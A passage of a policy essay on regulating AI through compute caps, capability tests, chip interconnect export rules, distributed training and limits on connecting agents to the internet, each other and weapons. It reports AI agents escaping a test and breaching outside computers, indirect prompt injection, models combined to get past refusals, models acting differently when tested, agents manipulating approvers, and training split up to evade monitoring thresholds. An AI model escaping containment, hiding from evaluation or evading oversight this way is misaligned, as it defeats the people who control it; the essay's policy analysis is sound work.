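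Running models is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This 750-fold drop is an extreme example, since the average rate would give at most a 47-fold drop over the same period. The decline slows with time after a level of performance is first reached. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish summary of the research, gives the decline as 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years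 later.

These are costs of using models, so the 13 cannot replace the six in the calculation about training. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers lower the cost of an answer without making training more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost falls five- to tenfold a year and attributes only part of that to better algorithms. Lower running costs still weaken a training cap, because the same money buys more reasoning from a permitted model each year.

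However, heavier spending on answers doesn't seem to explain most of the recent progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing, counting only results below a cost limit. Even under strict limits, the length doubled about every three months. The group acknowledges that models may be succeeding mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make them look more economical than they are.

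### Whether a cap can keep up

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed sixfold each year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, could perform 4.6 × 10²¹ operations in just over eight days at 40% of its peak speed, and a single H100 could do it in about four and a half months. Regulators would then have to track individual chips, including those bought legally years before.

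backslashN fears that unmonitored hardware may already be enough. Plan A, one of the proposals for an international agreement, assumed that researchers could safely publish better methods because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them, and backslashN thinks the Claude figures undermine this. The worry is premature for small clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and about 50 years for a run a tenth that size.

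The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would also restrict the research, which would slow the rise in b directly. This would be difficult to enforce. Data centres are large and need a lot of power, but a better training method may be a few lines of code or an idea explained in conversation. ChinaTalk lists blog posts and San Francisco house parties among the ways such ideas reach Chinese developers.

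AI models now do some of the research themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. If training efficiency were also improving twice as fast as before, the 2.6 years would shrink to 1.3.

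A stronger argument for limiting compute is that researchers need it to find better methods. They have to train models to learn whether an idea works, and some ideas can be shown to work only at large scale. Anthropic's budget suggests that any one model may use only a small share of a company's compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours of H100 time. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, so even a dozen such runs would account for less than a twentieth of annual spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and for experiments.

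This is a reason to limit a company's total computing capacity rather than the size of each run. Under a cap on single runs, a company could carry out thousands of experiments just below the cap. Bernie Sanders' moratorium on data centre construction would do more to slow the search for better methods, because it would stop total capacity from growing. It is unclear how much more, because Ho and colleagues' data come from years when compute was growing rapidly and don't show how fast methods would improve without that growth.

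### Testing abilities instead

Since the link between compute and capability keeps shifting, lawmakers could base a limit on tests of the models themselves. Kaplan prefers this to OpenAI's idea of using perplexity, or its logarithm, which developers call *pretraining loss*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a summary of his article, gives figures that show how much of the gain from later training this measure misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable.

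Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

Tests can become too easy to measure a model's ability precisely. METR measures how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model starts to fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If a law had set the limit at 24 hours, METR could not have said whether the model was legal. A test set like this needs harder tasks as models improve.

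A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job, either. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to mark, whereas real work often involves other people and changing goals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reported a trial of six models on the group's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capability index.

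Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no unit of improvement that, like the degree Celsius, represents the same amount anywhere on the scale. A law that only prohibits models from passing a particular test does not need such a unit. But OpenAI's proposal to limit how much smarter than people a model may be depends on measuring that difference, and an index built from benchmarks gives a different result if its designers choose different benchmarks.

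Results also depend on how much compute evaluators let the model use and which tools they give it, so a limited test can miss abilities that a customer with more compute or better tools would find. Kaplan adds that models are increasingly aware of being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent anyone from building it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run as well as before they use or release the model, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). An assessment made before training can only be a forecast. A developer can make one with Ho and colleagues' formula by training several small models and extending the line to the planned size. The line holds only while the methods stay the same. Reasoning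 models arrived in late 2024, and a forecast made in September 2024 from the trend in leading models would have underestimated the following year's progress.

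## Limits on connecting chips to one another

In October 2022, the US government issued an export rule that restricted AI chips partly according to how fast they could exchange data with other chips. This is the closest thing so far to a law on how interconnected a machine may be, although it covered only sales abroad, mainly to China, and the government dropped this part of the rule a year later. It is still the best evidence of what happens when a government limits the links between chips instead of the number of operations.

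### Why the chips need fast links

A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. Training takes much more memory, because for every weight the software usually also stores the latest adjustment, a more precise copy and two running averages of past adjustments. The total is about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 terabytes, which requires at least 14 H100s. Training the model in a practical amount of time requires many more, because a single H100 running at 40% of its peak would need about 500 years to perform the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for 15 trillion tokens.

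Engineers divide the work in several ways and usually combine them. In *data parallelism*, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every training step, the groups average their calculated adjustments so the copies stay identical. In *pipeline parallelism*, each chip handles a few layers of the network and passes its results to the next chip. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share each calculation and combine their partial results repeatedly within every layer. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so developers usually confine it to the chips inside one server, which Nvidia connects with its NVLink technology. Slower network cables join the servers.

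In data parallelism, each copy of the 70-billion-weight model produces one adjustment per weight, so it has about 140 gigabytes to exchange. That takes 0.16 seconds at 900 gigabytes per second, the NVLink speed of an H100, and 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. These times are simplified, because the 900 figure adds both directions together, many links share the load, and chips can send some results while they calculate others. Still, if a training step takes a few seconds, an exchange of 0.16 seconds hardly matters, while one of 140 seconds leaves the chips idle nearly all the time. A limit on connection speed could therefore prevent large training runs even if a developer owned any number of fast chips, unless the developer had a way to train with fewer exchanges.

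### The 600-gigabyte line

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, released a rule on 7 October 2022 with the stated aim of keeping China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to China to get a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, for any chip that could both exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than ordinary memory and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800.

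Exporters had to add up the transfer rates of all of a chip's inputs and outputs, using the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. The limit of 600 gigabytes per second also covered chips that someone could program to reach it, so Nvidia could not comply by shipping a fast chip with a slow setting that the customer could change.

Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, met both conditions for needing a licence. Its NVLink connection ran at 600 gigabytes per second, and its processing score was 4,992. Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, Nvidia had to change only one. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with NVLink reduced to 400 gigabytes per second, and in 2023 the H800, an H100 with NVLink reduced from 900 to 400. The H800's other main connection, to the rest of the server, adds 128 gigabytes per second, for a total of 528. Its processing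 score was still about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours in all, or about eight weeks on that cluster.

DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and in most layers it sends each token to eight of 256 small subnetworks, called experts. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips had to keep passing tokens to one another. Its engineers found that this would take about as long as the calculations. They scheduled the work so that each chip calculated on one batch of text while exchanging data for another. They also limited each token to four servers, sent some values as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and avoided tensor parallelism during training. On each chip, they assigned 20 of the 132 processing units, about 15%, to moving data instead of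 calculating.

These measures worked well. The training run performed 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations at about a third of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Meta reached about 40% of peak speed when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100s with full-speed links. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak speed is twice as high. Still, a rule that more than halved the speed of NVLink did not prevent a Chinese company from training one of the best open-weight models of its time.

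The case provides much less evidence about stricter limits, because a link of 400 gigabytes per second is still very fast. The rule also left the network between DeepSeek's servers at about 50 gigabytes per second per chip, the same as in many H100 clusters. Those slower links were the main reason for several of DeepSeek's methods, so its engineers might have used the same methods on H100s. Nobody has trained the same model on both chips under otherwise equal conditions, so it is hard to tell how much time or money DeepSeek lost because of the reduced links.

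### Why the bureau dropped the line

By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more, however slow its links are. This covered the A800 and H800. A chip scoring at least 1,600 also needs a licence if its performance per area of silicon is high enough. The bureau added this second test because a buyer could otherwise connect many smaller chips to match the power of restricted ones.

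Nvidia responded by reducing processing power instead. Its next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's processing score but kept the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

Sources differ on whether the United States still regulates the links between chips. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate measure, but its new definition of restricted chips dropped the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. In an August 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) listed interconnect speed among four measures that the bureau already used. The bureau still regulates some connections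 through a separate control on equipment that joins computers at more than 2 gigabytes per second per link.

### Fixed groups of chips

In the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on a much stricter limit. Manufacturers would sell AI chips in fixed sets of, for example, up to 256. Chips within a set could communicate at full speed, but the set's total traffic with anything outside it would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip would use a secret key, stored in tamper-proof hardware on the chip, to prove to the others that it belonged to the set. The bureau could exempt these chips from licensing because customers could use them for small and medium training runs but not for the largest ones.

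Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, later developed a version they called the "Fixed Set", according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes the idea as one way to make exported chips less useful for prohibited purposes. Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative, since nobody makes such chips, and considers limits on the surrounding network more practical in the near term. Ansari found no published analysis of how low the bandwidth would have to be to prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

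A set of 256 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. It would take nearly four months to reach 10²⁴ operations and about three years to reach 10²⁵. Chips twice as fast would halve these times, so the bureau would have to allow fewer chips per set as chips improved.

Joining sets by ordinary data parallelism would be impractical. If each set processes a million tokens per step, its calculations for the 70-billion-weight model take about four seconds. Exchanging results between sets then takes 140 seconds, so the chips are idle 97% of the time. About 35 sets connected this way would only match the speed of one set working alone.

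### Training with fewer exchanges

Developers can avoid most of this waiting by letting the copies of the model differ for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It adapts an older technique for training on data spread across many phones and other devices. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, every group of chips starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on its own share of the text for H steps. Only then do the groups compare results. In the simplest form of the method, the update is:

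new weights = old weights + s × average over groups of (group's weights − old weights)

The number s sets how far the weights move toward the average. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next one. Every group then starts again from the new weights. The groups communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so they send roughly 1/H as much data.

With H = 500, a set of 256 H100s limited to 1 gigabyte per second would work on the 70-billion-weight model for 34 minutes and then exchange data for 140 seconds. The exchanges would take up about 6% of its time instead of 97%.

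However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging very different copies can produce a worse model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with a model of 1.5 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens by eight workers. Their connections ran at 100 megabits per second, 80 times slower than the bureau's proposed limit.

| Steps between exchanges | Utilisation of the chips | Perplexity (lower is better) |
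|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.17 |

Exchanging less often kept the chips busier but made the model much worse. Adding workers also made it worse. With 16 workers exchanging every 100 steps, perplexity rose from 18.65 to 19.99.

Other experiments found smaller losses. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), two computers training a small language model reached a perplexity of 34.13 when they exchanged data at every step, 35.35 at every 128 steps, and 36.37 at every 512. With four computers, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging at every step. The paper's own method also compressed the data, which cut the traffic between two computers from 94 gigabytes to 6.7 with almost no further loss.

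Larger models have trained successfully over slow links too. Prime Intellect, an American startup, trained a 10-billion-weight model across three continents in late 2024. Communication reduced its chips' speed by about 17%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later version of the method, Decoupled DiLoCo, which trained a 12-billion-weight model in four regions of the United States. This version used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training and matched the quality of training in a single data centre. The links between the regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits (about 0.25 to 0.6 gigabytes) per second, so the bureau's proposal would have allowed them.

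Covenant-72B, which participants trained over the internet and released in March 2026, is larger still. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or about a seventh of the total for DeepSeek-V3.

The leading companies also train models across several sites, but with much faster connections. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, in multiple data centres that synchronised at every step. A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would prevent such a run, and Google would have to switch to a method like DiLoCo.

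### How much the limit would still prevent

Developers could avoid most of the effect of the bureau's proposal on medium-sized runs by having groups of chips exchange data only rarely. Twelve groups of 256 H100s, about 3,000 chips, could perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months. Researchers have tried training with similar numbers of groups, though mostly on much smaller models. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would need about 120 groups. Experiments with eight or 16 groups give little idea of how much quality a model would lose with 120, so the limit might still be a real obstacle at that scale.

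Better methods might soon make up for even a large loss of efficiency from training in separate groups. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability sixfold a year. At that rate, if training in separate groups doubled the compute needed, they would make up for the doubling in less than five months.

Reducing the bandwidth further would not help much, because developers could compress the data or exchange it less often. Making the sets smaller would be more effective. In DiLoCo, each set has to hold everything needed to train its copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, 256 H100s have enough memory for about 1.3 trillion weights, but eight have enough for only about 40 billion. A developer could split a larger model between sets, but the sets would then have to exchange results constantly. For a typical 70-billion-weight model, they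 would send about 16 gigabytes in each direction for every million tokens. This would take 16 seconds at the proposed limit, while a 256-chip set needs only four seconds for the calculation itself.

Small sets would also make the chips less useful to law-abiding customers. Amazon's Ergo model has 1.1 trillion weights at two bytes each, so storing them alone takes at least 28 H100s. A hospital or university that could buy only sets of eight would struggle to run it.

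Limiting the speed of links between groups of chips would do little to slow some kinds of training. When a model improves by attempting problems many times, separate groups can each generate attempts and send back only the text. They need new weights from time to time, but sending a 70-billion-weight model at 1 gigabyte per second takes 140 seconds. This kind of training now accounts for much of the progress in reasoning.

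Training on scattered groups of chips also makes a run harder to detect. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A developer could have stayed below both thresholds by using smaller clusters with slow links between them. Ansari adds that software for recognising AI training from a data centre's activity becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several providers. Belfield (2024) proposed an international treaty on advanced chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but acknowledged that the case for it would be much weaker if distributed training advanced.

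Governments may find it more useful to monitor the links between chips than to limit them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose network taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips and check whether it matched the work the developer had declared. Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, though engineers must first solve several technical and security problems. Developers could not hide a training run from the taps by splitting the chips into groups that rarely exchange data, because the chips within each group would still exchange data constantly. But inspectors can install taps only on chips they know about, so Baker and colleagues say inspectors would also have to look for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

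## Limits on connecting AI systems to the internet, to each other and to critical machinery

A finished model only produces text or other data, and the effect of that output depends on what the operator has connected the model to. An *AI agent* is a model with tools that turn some of its output into actions, such as running a program, sending an email or paying a bill. A law limiting agents' connections could cover their access to the internet, their exchanges with other agents, or their control of equipment such as power stations and weapons. The United States has no general limit on any of these. The nearest thing to an international consensus concerns only the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

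### Access to the internet

An internet connection lets an agent reach other people's computers. OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 reached computers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Outsiders can also use the connection to manipulate the agent. In what security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them as if they came from its user, handing over private data or approving a payment.

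The strictest remedy is to isolate AI agents. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that agents trade work with one another in a market separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check their code, payments and messages before these took effect in the real world.

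In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a much milder bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards within a year for organisations that use AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Gottheimer, 2026), the standards would explain how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and revoke their access or interactions at any moment.

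The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, though federal agencies and contractors would have to build them into how they buy and use agents. The act would not specify what an agent may connect to. A company could give its agents access to everything it owns and still follow the standards, as long as it knew about the agents and could cut them off. Voluntary standards sometimes become binding, and National Law Review expects NIST's work on agents to become what the market demands and then to be written into rules for particular industries. The bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January unless it passes first.

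A breach is easy to define on an isolated machine because any traffic across the boundary is a violation. Once an agent is allowed to use the internet, its operator has to pick out the harmful requests from thousands of ordinary ones. OpenAI worked out what its agents had done only after the July attack was over, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*. An inventory like the one in the Stop Rogue AI Act would help a company find a stray agent on its own network, but it would help less against an agent attacking from someone else's network.

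### Agents working together

Connecting agents to one another may produce abilities that none of them has alone. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A divides up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings, and Agent D runs code to find trends in those figures. Agent A then writes the summary. If B cannot run code and D cannot search, neither could have produced the report alone.

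Tomašev and colleagues think artificial general intelligence could first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents. Specialised agents are cheaper than a leading model for most jobs, so businesses have a reason to combine them. Shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. This could also happen suddenly if someone introduced a coordinating agent much better at dividing up work.

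Part of this argument is now out of date. The paper, from December 2025, noted that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. About two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 was well past that mark, by METR's estimate of 12 hours. There is less reason to combine a model with others if it can do the whole job alone, although it may still cost more than they do.

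The evidence for collective abilities is thin. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) call the discussion "quite speculative" and say they knew of no group of advanced agents that had developed goals or agency of its own. They do describe an experiment on a narrower problem, in which Erik Jones and colleagues (2024) paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with a weaker model, a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards. When asked for code with deliberate security holes, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, because the researchers sent the difficult but innocent-looking parts to Claude and the openly harmful parts to Llama.

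Together, the two models got around a restriction that had worked on each one separately, which is worrying. But a person had worked out how to divide the tasks, and the result doesn't show that a group of agents becomes more intelligent than its best member.

Mistakes also accumulate in groups of agents, a weakness that the patchwork argument tends to leave out. If a job goes through four agents and each does its part correctly 90% of the time, the result is right only 66% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody catches them. With ten agents, it is right 35% of the time. Agents can check one another's work, but that adds to the cost, and low cost was the main reason for using several of them.

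### What a limit on one model would miss

Even so, lawmakers should take the possibility seriously, because the existing thresholds and the proposed caps on training compute apply to each model separately. A developer could train 20 specialised models with 9 × 10²³ operations each, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ in total, and every model would be under the cap of 10²⁴ in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

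The agents might also belong to 20 different companies, none of which knew what the whole group could do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit any "system" that exceeds humans in most domains. A court could decide that a network of agents is a system, but it would then have to decide who had built it. Anthony Aguirre's cap on the speed of a running system has a similar gap, since a regulator would need to know which agents to count together and which data centres they were running in.

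Testing each model separately does not solve the problem either. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a 2026 paper on economies of autonomous agents, identifies a gap between verifying each agent and ensuring that the whole system is safe. Tomašev and colleagues would monitor the network itself by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents have formed a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of data.

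They would keep the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do, because they expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. The operator of a private market can keep triggers secret, but a criminal law has to be public.

A cap on individual models would still do some good, because a network of weak agents is likely to be less capable than a similar network of strong ones.

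### Closed markets and automatic halts

In the closed market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, every agent would have a digital identity that nobody could forge, tied to a legal owner. Its registered role would determine which tools and data it could use. Firewalls would divide the market into sections, so an agent that runs code could not directly call one with access to data. In the financial report example, Agent C's figures would have to pass through a monitored gateway before they reached Agent D. This would slow the work, but it would let the market's operator check the figures at the gateway and stop them if necessary.

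The market would also have automatic halts, or *circuit breakers*, like those of a stock exchange. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues cite later research that found high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A five-second automatic pause in trading of one important futures contract helped end the fall.

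For agents, the trigger might be a jump in the number of transactions, a group taking over most of the computing power, or new tools appearing at an unusual rate. The first response could be mild, such as charging more per transaction or slowing down particular agents. In an emergency, the operator would pause all non-essential activity until people worked out what was wrong. Hammond and colleagues add that regulators could limit how many agents interact at once, perhaps by charging for congestion.

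Automatic halts are harder to apply to AI agents than to stock exchanges. An exchange can stop trading because every order passes through its computers, while agents on the open internet have no such common point. Automatic halts therefore depend on getting agents into a closed market first, and the owners of the most dangerous agents have the least reason to join one. The system must also trace and stop any work that a halted agent has passed on to others, or that work will continue. Whoever controls the central machinery could also misuse it, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture it.

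### Weapons and critical machinery

When software controls weapons or machinery, its mistakes can be impossible to undo. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues note that the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

The rules are most developed for nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Congress enacted the section under the title "Sense of Congress", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, and lawmakers normally use that label for non-binding statements. The section also allows for AI in early warning and strategic communications,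 according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made broadly similar statements, and the Trump administration repeated the American statement in May 2026. But the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed definitions and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle.

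In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in its draft of the next defence act, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House passed its own version of the act in July while the Senate was deadlocked, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and Congress was still working on the act in early December. The rule's prospects may improve next year because Jack Reed, one of the two senators behind it, is in line to chair the committee, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

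A ban on AI making the final decision would still let AI shape the information behind it. A president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. If AI had detected the missiles, judged the report reliable and drawn up the list of targets, the president would have little independent information to check its conclusions against. The operators in 2003 also had the final say. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out. Her bill would also class any use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as a "high-consequence" application, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

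For other weapons, a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't clearly define them. The Senate draft is more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. According to MeriTalk's report on the committee's vote, the draft also orders a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. That would connect many more agents to military networks.

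Target records would help American investigators work out the cause of an accident, but nobody has an equivalent for checking on a rival. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what software runs in a command bunker, so China and the United States have to rely on each other's assurances about that software.

Connecting AI to civilian machinery has attracted less attention. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government step in if a model in critical infrastructure ignored instructions, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. But this power would apply only after the model had been connected.

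### Output carried by hand

If a law banned connecting the most powerful models to the internet, a company could keep its model on an isolated computer and have employees copy the output, including programs, emails and trading orders, onto online machines. The model could then affect much of what a connected one could, without being connected in the ordinary sense. Tomašev and colleagues consider a related case, in which a network of agents sets the goals and gives people only narrow or physical jobs.

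Isolation would still slow the model down and give employees a chance to read what they were copying, but they would struggle to keep up. A model writing 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 an hour. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, so it would take 18 people to read the output of one copy, and they could still miss what is wrong with a program. Before long, employees would probably be moving whole files on a memory stick. A useful law would have to cover what people do with the output as well as how they connect the computer, for instance by requiring an expert to approve certain kinds of program before anyone runs them.

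A working firewall can keep a model offline as well as a missing cable can, but a capable agent can search the firewall's settings and any flaws it may have for a way through. The agent cannot plug in a cable without help from a person or a robot. Inspectors can also check for cables and wireless equipment more easily than for mistakes in a firewall. However, a missing cable blocks everything, including security updates and harmless searches, so employees will be tempted to plug one in.

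Lawmakers could write a rule that counts any connection a software change could open, as the 2022 US export rule did for chips. A model behind a firewall would then count as connected, but a model on a computer with no network hardware would not.

### The cost of disconnecting

The main objection to all of these limits is that most of an agent's usefulness comes from being connected. An agent that can't look anything up, run a program or pay for anything can't do much of the work that people want from it. Tomašev and colleagues accept this. What they call the "leakage problem" is that a market of agents is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so also lets things go wrong.

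Some legislators want AI systems to be more connected. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted an AI AGENT Act that would guarantee AI agents secure access to certain large online platforms, with a federal registry of trusted agents, according to a summary from his office. One aim is to let people change agents without losing access to the platforms they use.

One compromise is partial connection, in which an agent could read freely through an approved gateway but would need permission to spend money or change anything. This works well when such actions are rare. In a large network they would be common, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve their requests.

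The objection is also much weaker in some settings. A company testing an unreleased model has no customers waiting for it, so isolation does little harm beyond making the tests less realistic, and OpenAI's models broke out during a test. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions also has little downside, unless a government believes that only an automatic response will deter an attack. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation even if its leaders were dead. Hammond and colleagues point out that there would have been little chance to call it off once it was triggered.

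Isolation would be very hard to sustain for the ordinary agents that businesses use every day. A company whose agent had to stop and ask for permission would lose customers to one whose agent did not. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for agents with a safety certificate, but they admit that the risks of a complex task are often impossible to estimate in advance, which would make the certificate hard to price.

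## The argument for hardware, and how software controls have performed

People who want an off-switch in hardware usually argue that an advanced AI system could get around anything made of software. For the switch to keep such a system under control, four things have to be true:

1. An AI system can alter, deceive or ignore a software control.
2. It cannot do this to a hardware control.
3. The people who hold the hardware control can reach every machine the system runs on.
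4. They will notice the trouble, make the right decision and act in time.

Hardware and software off-switches must both reach every machine and act in time, so the argument for preferring hardware depends on the claim that AI can defeat software but not a physical device. Louis Del Monte relied on this claim.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, made a similar case at a conference in Santa Clara in September 2025. He said that safety "has to be built into the hardware", according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. Ho said that much of today's safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that somebody can pull the plug. He called the models "really devious" and wanted to be certain that pulling the plug would be possible, though he didn't say that it wasn't. He proposed off-switches in the "orchestration fabric" that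 coordinates a cluster, sensors in the chips to detect unusual patterns of computing, and protected areas of each chip to enforce safety policies.

An off-switch in the orchestration fabric may really be a software control, because software usually does much of the work of coordinating a cluster.

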